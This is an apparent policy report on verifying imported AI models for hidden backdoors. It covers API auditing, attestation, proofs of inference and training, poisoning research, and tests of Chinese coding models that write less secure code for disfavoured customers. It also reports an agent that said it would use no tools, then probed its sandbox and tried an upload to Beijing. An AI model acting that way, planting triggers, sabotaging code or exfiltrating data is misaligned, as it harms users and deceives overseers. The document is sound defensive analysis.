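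All these tests need the claimed model's weights as a reference, so a state renting a closed model can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this for APIs that return token probabilities. They request a single token many times and compare the average probabilities over time. This method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A ministry could use it to detect that the model had changed, but not to determine whether the change was an ordinary update or a new backdoor.

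### Noticing one request in 10,000

Suppose a provider treats one request in 10,000 differently, choosing at random. The chance that n test requests include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If one in 10,000 requests contains a trigger, an audit of 400 randomly chosen requests has only a 4% chance of including one that does. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests, and 99% takes about 46,000. At one cent per request, 30,000 would cost $300.

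Even if a test of 30,000 requests includes one that gets special treatment, the ministry may not notice it among the answers, especially if the payload is a subtle flaw in code. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets the special treatment, which raises the share of flawed programs from 10% to 15% for those requests. Across all requests, the share would rise from 10% to 10.0005%. To detect that rise by counting flaws, the ministry would need more than 50 billion programs from the suspect service and as many from a clean one.

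The calculation also assumes that the tester's requests are as likely to get special treatment as anyone else's. If the provider gives special treatment only to the tax authority's account, none of 30,000 requests from another account will get it.

### Proof of which model answered

Secure hardware can give stronger evidence about what ran. Some recent AI chips can run a model in a protected area that the machine's operator can't alter. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a secret key. The customer compares the signed fingerprint with the expected one, a check called attestation.

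The protection slows the model modestly. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, the protection reduced output by 15% for a single user and by 3% with 64 requests at once, and it lengthened the wait for the first word by 9% to 16%. However, the customer has to trust the chip's maker, which may be in a third country. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the customer must also trust the maker's secret keys and built-in software, and that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

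With a cryptographic proof of inference, the importing state does not have to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation, and some systems also keep the weights secret.

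Such proofs used to be much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a 2024 system needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, Solberg produced a proof for 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one newer chip (*Sable*, 2026). This still took 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens, but cost only 6.4 cents. A ministry that wanted proofs for 10,000 requests of this length a day would pay about $640 and receive about 1.4 terabytes of proofs daily.

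Sable has two drawbacks for an importer. Its proofs apply only if the provider serves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a closed model, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model, with about 400 billion weights. But by default each of its proofs checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random choices made during generation.

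FlashProve-Next is meant to cover more of the service. The provider commits to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens as well as the weights, and it can run the model as usual. To save work, the proof checks only a random sample of the computation and tolerates some violations. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed that limit to catch providers that cut costs, and it may be enough for that purpose. It is far too loose to catch a backdoor, since changing a few tokens can break a login check. Lowering the limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work and would still allow that change.

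Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs can connect an API to weights that someone has examined, and can show that the provider has not swapped the model since the last test. For that, the fingerprint must cover the system prompt, the filters and any other model that might answer. The ministry also needs evidence for its real requests, since a provider could otherwise run the attested model only for testers. Neither method shows that the model is free of hidden triggers, because if the committed model has a backdoor, its triggered answers will also come with valid proofs.

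### Getting closer to the weights

An importer that finds API access inadequate can negotiate to host the model on its own machines, to have the provider deposit the weights with a third party (escrow), or to send inspectors to the provider.

| Arrangement | What examiners can do | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Send prompts and compare answers | The weights and the whole service around them |
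| Escrowed weights | Run white-box tests on the deposited copy | That the live service uses this copy, with no harmful additions |
| Inspection at the provider | Run white-box tests and look at prompts, routing and filters | That the provider showed them everything and changes nothing later |
| Local hosting with access to the weights | Run white-box tests, control updates and cut outside connections | That the weights contain no backdoor their tests would miss |

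Local hosting gives the importer the most control. The provider no longer sees the requests, so it can't single out the tax authority's account, and it can't change the model overnight. Some providers might agree only if secure hardware hid the weights from the customer. The ministry would still control the network and the updates, but it could not run white-box tests without the weights, so it would also need escrow or inspection. A very large model may also need more computing equipment than the ministry can afford.

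Escrow suits a provider that won't let customers hold its weights. Examiners could work in a closed facility and use the deposited copy as a reference, which tests of a closed API otherwise lack. They could check the live service against it with statistical tests, or with a method such as *TOPLOC*, which records fingerprints of a model's internal activity. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in *TOPLOC*'s tests they revealed every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision. Checking them requires the weights, which an escrow examiner would have but an ordinary API customer doesn't. At every update, the provider would have to deposit a new copy and the examiners would have to repeat their tests.

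Inspection at the provider's premises is the only one of these arrangements that lets outsiders see how the live service routes and filters requests. Inspectors who are only allowed to watch a demonstration learn little more than API customers do. To learn more, inspectors need to run their own software on the weights, choose which machines to examine, and record a fingerprint of everything that affects the answers. If the service then provides attestation, the ministry can check every day after the inspectors leave that the service still matches that fingerprint. The provider may still learn which tests the inspectors use and prepare its next model to pass them, so inspectors should bring some tests on machines that the provider can't read, or run them on a copy held in escrow.

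## What have tests of foreign models in use found?

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a hidden trigger that a major developer planted in a model it released. Testers have found that some Chinese coding models write less secure code when the prompt says the code is for certain customers. The backdoor in the ministry's coding model would look much the same from outside. The most likely cause seems to be political training that also affected the code the models write, but the published tests can't rule out that the behavior was intended, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

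### Weaker code for certain customers

The first detailed evidence came from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company ran the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, outside DeepSeek's own app and API so that no filter there could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which described who the code was for. One version asked for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions and sent each one five times with every task, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

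DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19% of the time when no customer was named, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community with password storage and an admin panel but no working login, so anyone could open the panel. A website it built for football fans had much milder flaws.

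*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, extended the idea to four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 Booz Allen asked each model to build software such as an internal admin console, first without saying who it was for and then "for a United States federal agency". It also measured how often the models refused US government tasks that the Chinese government would oppose, such as building a whistleblower platform for Chinese dissidents.

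| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the customer was a US agency | Refusals of tasks sensitive in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, one of which was American. A buyer who cared only about secure code would have chosen it.

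*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) reports a narrower test with a stricter measure of harm. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted a flaw only if an attack worked.

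Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. It also edited the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the test. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the absolute figures:

| What Hirundo compared | Original Qwen3-Coder | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps, US defence contractor against Chinese defence contractor | 70% against 59% | 56% against 55% |
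| Apps that leaked users' secrets, Hong Kong democracy group against neutral customer | 47% against 37% | 26% against 30% |
| Hackable apps when the prompt also asked for secure code, US contractor against neutral customer | 74% against 59% | 49% against 48% |

Usually, the app leaked a secret because it checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user.

Hirundo and Booz Allen both had a commercial reason to look for a gap and to publish one, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. Hirundo sells evaluation and repair of open-weight models, and its study advertises the repaired version. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, and its report recommends that Washington block Chinese models from government use.

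### Could the differences be chance?

CrowdStrike's Tibet figure is less certain than the number of prompts suggests, because each version of the system prompt received only 250 answers. If the baseline of 19% also rests on 250 answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so about six would cross the usual 5% threshold even if the customer made no difference. CrowdStrike mentions no correction for this in its description of the method. The main argument against chance is that the names with clear effects were ones the Chinese government is known to dislike, and random variation would be no more likely to affect those names than others.

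The scoring could also have introduced errors. A human check of 85 scores found that the automatic judge had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. That 9% error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect, but the errors could produce the effect only if the judge marked code written for Tibet as vulnerable more often than similar code for other customers.

Booz Allen's results are harder to assess. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the team scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so often. If the scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination had fewer than eight. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but reports no significance tests or margins of error. The 130% figure is also a relative change in a score, so it could mean a rise from 1 to 2.3 or from 10 to 23.

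The headline finding that three of four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government includes DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose score rose by 5%. Claude's score fell by 18%, a much larger change. Only the Qwen result is large enough to stand out without margins of error.

Another claim in the appendix conflicts with the published refusal rates. Booz Allen paired tasks about China with similar ones about Russia, and according to the appendix, every Chinese model always refused the China version and completed the Russia version. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's average refusal rate on tasks of this kind was 8%, which is too low for a model that refused all the China tasks.

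Hirundo's samples are larger, and each of its three gaps would arise by chance only roughly 2% to 3% of the time. However, it chose the programming task because that task had shown the clearest gap in an initial look at 11, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). If the customer's name had no effect on any of the 11 tasks, there would still be a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) that at least one showed a statistically significant gap. Collecting new apps for the main test would solve this problem for the programming task but wouldn't show whether the gap exists on other tasks. Each of the three gaps also compares a different pair of customers or measures a different harm, and the more combinations of customers and harms a tester can choose from, the easier it is to find three that show a gap.

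The two studies of Qwen3-Coder partly support each other. Both found weaker code for American customers, but one found a rise of 130% and the other a rise of 19%. They used different tasks, scores and comparison customers, so neither exactly replicates the other. Antipov reports that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, and the anoni.net community had found no third-party replication by 1 November. For now, there is fairly good evidence that Qwen3-Coder treats some customers worse, but poor evidence of how much worse.

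### Intent or side effect?

None of the three companies claims to have shown intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Booz Allen writes that it saw no backdoors in the generated code and has no proof that the flaws are intentional. Hirundo concedes in an appendix that it can't tell from its study whether anyone created the gap on purpose, but in the main text it compares the model to a sleeper agent and calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors".

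CrowdStrike suggests that the worse code may be an unintended side effect of political training. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to treat certain groups as suspect. A model may then learn to associate those groups with bad things in general and give them worse answers of every kind, including code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

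Several details fit this explanation better than sabotage. One of DeepSeek-R1's programs for a bank in Tibet wasn't valid code, and a saboteur would want the code to run so that the customer would install it. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of attempts, often after drawing up a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike tested the weights with no outside filter, so it calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Someone deliberately trained the model to be wary of Falun Gong, but refusals this frequent are open bias, not a hidden trigger. In Booz Allen's tests, the two models that refused most, MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder, also had the largest rises in vulnerabilities. One would expect this if the same training caused both, though with four models the match could easily be luck.

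Outside experts quoted in Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* also doubt that anyone planted the behaviour. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found Booz Allen's study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had chosen these triggers on purpose. He suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of political fine-tuning and that the effect was small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, considered the evidence too weak to support any causal claim. He also found the prompts unnatural, since a real official would be unlikely to tell the model who they work for. Heim answers that objection by noting that coding agents read whole codebases, where a licence notice may name the agency that owns the code.

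Booz Allen's report lists both online services and locally hosted copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. If so, a filter or hidden instruction in the provider's service could have contributed to the results, and an importer who downloaded the weights might not see the same behaviour.

Hirundo's repair is the only experiment that tries to identify a cause. The company says it used no programming tasks and none of the test's customer descriptions when it removed the political alignment, yet the gaps closed, as they should if the alignment caused them. But the repair also reduced flaws for neutral customers, from 59% to 48% when the prompt asked for secure code, so it changed more than the model's politics. A gap can also stop being statistically significant without shrinking by a significant amount. By a rough calculation from the published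 percentages, only the change for the Hong Kong group is too large to attribute to chance.

The modified model also still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as a reaction to the type of organisation rather than the country. Even if the modification had closed every gap, that would not have ruled out a planted trigger, because retraining on unrelated examples sometimes weakens backdoors too.

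Better experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Result if the gap is chance | Result if it is a side effect of political training | Result if someone planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on new tasks chosen in advance | The gap disappears | It persists on many kinds of task | It persists on the tasks the attacker targeted |
| Name other groups the developer's government dislikes | No pattern | The worse the model's attitude to a group, the worse the code | Only the attacker's chosen customers get worse code |
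| Ask for something harmless, such as a recipe page or a translation | No difference | Quality falls there too | Quality stays normal |
| Classify the flaws | The same mix for everyone | All sorts of errors, including code that doesn't run | Mostly flaws that an attacker can exploit |
| Test versions of the model from before its political training | No gap in any version | No gap before that training | The gap may appear earlier or later |

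An outsider with the weights could run the first four, and they would cost little compared with the decisions that depend on them. But they would not rule out a careful attacker, who could choose a common flaw and a politically sensitive trigger so that the result would look like a side effect. For example, the missing ownership check appeared in more than a third of Hirundo's apps for neutral customers, so no single instance of it is suspicious.

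None of the four Chinese developers answered Fox News' questions about Booz Allen's report, and the anoni.net community found no response from the Qwen team to Hirundo's study. Their silence is not evidence of sabotage, since companies often ignore criticism from countries where their competitors are based.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

One incident looked more like a payload. In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere describes testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in a closed sandbox. Asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage folder in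 Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000. When the company ran the same prompt again, the model produced a correct detection rule, so the prompt alone was not a reliable trigger. To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of the command it had generated and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an internal address that cloud servers use to look up information about themselves, according to ChinaTechNews' *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026).

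Cohere can't tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by TechCrunch think it was a training quirk. That seems right, because Alibaba probably trains its agents on its own cloud, where uploading a test file to company storage would be an ordinary step. A model that had seen many records of such uploads might occasionally reproduce one. A placeholder string would also be of little use to a spy. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register when KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) covered the incident a day later.

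Cohere competes with Alibaba and markets its own models to governments, so it gains from distrust of Chinese ones. But its practical warning holds whatever caused the behaviour. A service that handles ten million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such calls, and with normal internet access, the file would have left the machine. A ministry would need to run about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 behaviour at least once.

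### Few equivalent tests of Western models

AI models often write insecure code, whoever made them. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 programming tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, a company that sells code-security tools, paid for the study. The test didn't vary the customer, so it doesn't show whether these models treat some customers worse than others.

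The other studies offer little comparison with Western models. CrowdStrike tested two unnamed Western open-weight models and published how often they wrote vulnerable code when no customer was mentioned, but it gave no figures for how naming a customer changed their code. Booz Allen tested one American model, and Hirundo tested none.

All three studies also chose mainly names that matter to the Chinese or US government. A fair test of an American model would use customers that the US government distrusts, such as a Chinese telecoms company or an Iranian ministry. Booz Allen's list included a Chinese government agency and a group affiliated with Islamic State, but its published charts compare only a US agency with a neutral customer. If Claude also wrote worse code for some disfavoured groups, the side-effect explanation for the Chinese models would be much stronger. If it didn't, an importer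 would have more reason to worry about the Chinese models.

This gap in the evidence matters most to states other than the United States and China. A ministry in Brazil or India imports models from both, and it has almost no public evidence of this kind about the American ones.

### What governments have tested

The published government evaluations measured things other than hidden triggers. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation covered performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94%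 of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These are serious weaknesses, but they concern outside attacks on an ordinary model. The evaluation doesn't list any search for a hidden trigger, and the large number of ordinary jailbreaks would have made such a search harder.

When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it measured skill in hacking, programming, science and mathematics, along with censorship in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The language of the prompt changed the model's answers, but this too was open bias, which ordinary questions revealed. The published evaluation did not look for triggers that testers would not have thought to try.

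The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI examined how much Kimi K3 could help an attacker in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They don't report any search for hidden triggers either.

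An importing state should therefore not use these evaluations to clear a model as secure. Each institute may have run more tests in secret, but a foreign ministry can't rely on tests that nobody has described.

### The House committees' warning

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. One of the five findings in the House Homeland Security Committee document is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true of language models in general, and the detection results for planted backdoors support it.

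According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees' investigation focused on the Chinese models' origin, data and training, on whether their developers had copied American models, and on how companies acquire the Chinese models. The evidence the committees list is mostly about who uses the models and why. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, held closed meetings with agencies and academics, and reviewed published research, including a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. They list no tests of their own on the models.

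The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published. But according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), one of the report's 12 recommendations is that the government should evaluate Chinese models systematically. This suggests that the committees don't think anyone has done so yet.

### What the absence of a finding is worth

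The closest publicly known case to a planted trigger in a major model is Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek R1. Pliny was an outsider helping users get around the developer's rules, so the case is not evidence that a developer or a government has planted anything against its customers.

The tests so far rule out some crude possibilities. Hirundo's figures imply that, on its one task, naming a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one raised the share of hackable apps by between 1 and 21 percentage points. Since 30% of the apps for the US contractor withstood every attack, Qwen3-Coder does not sabotage every program for such a customer.

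Conspicuous payloads also have a fair chance of being noticed. Cohere reported the attempted upload about two months after Qwen3.8-Flash-Next became public, although the behaviour was extremely rare. By then people had downloaded the model more than three million times, and some of them monitor what it does on their networks. Flawed code is much less likely to be noticed. When Hirundo ran a standard code scanner over 1,840 of its apps, the scanner flagged two, while the BaxBench attacks succeeded against 1,144.

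Like a clean scan, the lack of a public finding hardly changes the chance that a well-hidden trigger exists, because the public tests would rarely find a capable attacker's backdoor. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions of the customer, Booz Allen 27 and Hirundo five. Nearly all of the named customers came from politics, security or well-known companies, and the testers put the names in the system prompt, where a model would be most likely to react to them. None of the lists included the tax authority of a particular importing state, or a trigger that depends on a date, a coding style or several signs at once.

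The public record may also be incomplete, because an intelligence service that found a trigger in a foreign model might keep the discovery secret, either to watch who used the trigger or to use it itself.

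## Would knowing how the model was trained settle the matter?

Knowing how the model was trained would only partly settle the matter. A complete record of training would let an importing state inspect every example the model learned from, but someone would still have to recognise the few that installed a backdoor. Methods for proving that such a record is true have so far worked only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

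### What a developer can publish

The simplest evidence is a signed record of origin. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model file and signs it. A ministry that gets the same fingerprint from its own copy knows that nobody altered the model after the developer signed it. This check works for models of any size. A computer processing a gigabyte a second would need about 14 minutes to fingerprint a model with 405 billion weights. But a signature protects only against later tampering, because a developer that had planted a backdoor would sign the file too.

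Some developers publish far more. A fully open model comes with its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The American non-profit Ai2 released one such model, *Olmo 3*, in November 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of a Swiss model offer every training dataset for download. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a release that includes 386 saved training states and the exact order of the data, so an outsider can regenerate the data used at any step and resume training from any saved state.

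In the example of the ministry's coding model, analysts with the training data could find every document that names the tax authority and check those containing login code. They could also search for any suspicious phrase a scanner produced. Both searches require some idea of the trigger or the payload.

### Looking for 250 documents

With no clue to guide them, analysts would be searching for very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

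Models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but did not need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

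Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtle payload or to poison a much larger model. If they were, finding them would be extremely hard. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, according to the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report*. That is about 12 billion documents if their average length matches that of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. A random sample of a million would have only a 2% chance of including any of the 250.

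An AI model could read all 12 billion documents. But if it wrongly flagged one ordinary document in 10,000, analysts would face 1.2 million false alarms. A filter can easily remove gibberish, but a working program with a gap in its login check looks like a lot of other code on the internet.

Fine-tuning data is easier to check because there is far less of it. It may also need the closest checking, since Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor planted earlier. But an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive further training has less reason to plant it late.

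### Did the published data produce these weights?

A dishonest developer could publish clean data and train on something else. An importing state could check by repeating the training, but by the same rule of thumb as for retraining, the chip time for Nvidia's 20-trillion-token run would cost about $14 million. The resulting model also would not exactly match the original, because different chips add numbers in different orders. This changes the rounding, and the tiny differences grow as training continues.

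*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved the rounding problem for small models. The developer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded whenever another chip might round differently. An auditor who repeats the training using that record gets identical weights. If the auditor's weights differ, the two sides compare fingerprints of their checkpoints, halving the range each time, until they find where the runs diverged.

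Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, avoid most of the repetition. Their test relies on the fact that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an advantage that then fades. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average L(d′, W) − L(d, W)

Auditors can compare the model's error in predicting a text with its average error on texts that the developer kept out of training. The model's advantage on the first text should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer says it trained on that text. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. Auditors only need to test about 1% of the data.

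This test cannot reveal secret additions, because the auditors do not have the secret texts to test. Large additions may show up as unusually big changes in the weights, but Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap. Their software runs alongside the training program and keeps a signed record of every step, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. Nobody can change an earlier entry without breaking the chain of signatures. The software also repeats a random sample of steps, 1% in the tests, to check that the declared data lead to the recorded weights. Suppose a developer slips 250 undeclared documents into 250 different steps. The chance that the software repeats at least one of those steps is

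1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the developer packs the poisoned documents into 20 steps, the chance falls to 18%, although Souly and colleagues found that poisoning concentrated in this way needs more documents to work.

The record is only as trustworthy as the software that signs it, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble the software's code and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but it is harder to justify for an intelligence service.

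A cryptographic proof does not depend on trusted software. The developer commits to its data and weights, then proves that each training step followed the declared arithmetic. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps for the largest model would take about three days on one chip, which would be practical for a supplier of fine-tuned models.

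Proving a whole pre-training run (the long first stage, on general text) is far harder. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In June 2026 they proposed a cheaper design, in which devices record traffic between the training machines, and auditors demand proofs for random samples of the work. They expect it to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and think a working prototype is about three years away. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

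| Evidence | What it can show | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file | Nobody altered the file after signing | Minutes of computing | Works at any size |
| Exact repetition (Srivastava and colleagues) | The declared data and code produced the weights | At least as much as the original training | 117 million weights |
| Memorisation test (Choi and colleagues) | The developer used the data it declared | About 1.3% of the original training | 1 billion |
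| Signed training record (Liu and Sharma) | The developer probably added no undeclared data | Up to 19% more training time | 2 billion |
| Cryptographic proof (Xia and colleagues) | Each fine-tuning step followed the declared procedure | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |

A state that commissions its own training can also check for backdoors by having several cloud providers run the same short stretches of training and comparing the resulting models. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. When half of the providers planted backdoors, it identified 99.6% of them. The method requires that some providers be honest and that none collude. The customer must also choose the data and the starting weights, so the method cannot help with a model that a foreign developer has already trained.

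None of these methods would catch an exporter that includes its poisoned documents in the training data it declares. If 250 of them are among 12 billion others in the published data, the exporter can pass every check without lying about what it trained on.

### Who chooses the random numbers?

Training involves many random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. A program can calculate them all from one number, called the seed. The theoretical backdoors hidden in random starting weights leave the data and code unchanged, so an auditor who repeated the run with the same seed would reproduce the backdoor and find nothing wrong. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can also plant a backdoor just by reordering the training examples.

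The importer therefore needs some assurance that the developer did not pick the random numbers to suit itself. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H turns any input into a random-looking fingerprint, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the fingerprints end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses. The formula was meant to stop a developer from inventing a second dataset that would lead to the same weights, but it also stops the developer from setting the starting weights by hand.

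The developer can still choose among about 4.3 billion values of r, and changing one character of the data also gives a new seed, so it could try many seeds and keep one it liked. To prevent this, the importer could supply r after the developer has published a fingerprint of the data. A public lottery draw could supply r for every importer at once. Auditors would then have to check that training began from the weights that the seed produces.

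All this has to be agreed before training starts, so it cannot help with models already on the market. Choi and colleagues' method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance. If the data and code are public, a state could retrain the model with its own random seed. That would remove a backdoor planted through the original random numbers or undeclared data, but not one planted through the published data.

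The theorems about starting weights do not apply to today's language models, so an importer with little bargaining power should ask for the training data before asking for control of the random seed.

### Why an exporter might refuse

A company's refusal to disclose how it trained a model is weak evidence of a backdoor, because an honest company also has good reasons to keep its training private. Competitors could copy its methods, and the data might expose it to lawsuits over copyright or privacy. Choi and colleagues' method requires the company to show auditors its data, weights and code. Cryptographic proofs can hide the data, but most still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The record would also cost $19 million for a $100 million training run, if Liu and Sharma's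 19% held at that scale.

Companies that earn their money elsewhere have less to lose. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Nvidia says that for partners building AI for governments, openness about training data matters as much as capability. A large customer might persuade other developers to accept some middle course:

- The developer could publish only a fingerprint of its data at release. If an incident occurred later, investigators could demand the data and check that they matched.
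- Inspectors could repeat parts of the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses this idea but says it still needs research and development.
- The developer could keep the data secret and answer questions about them with proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system of this kind called ZkAudit. A ministry might ask how many examples mention the tax authority near login code.

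### Can fully open models replace the imports?

Fully open models are probably good enough for some jobs. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows the 32-billion-weight base model scoring within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and code. AMD's fully open model uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that it matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number of weights per token. A ministry that wants to summarise letters or sort documents may not need anything stronger.

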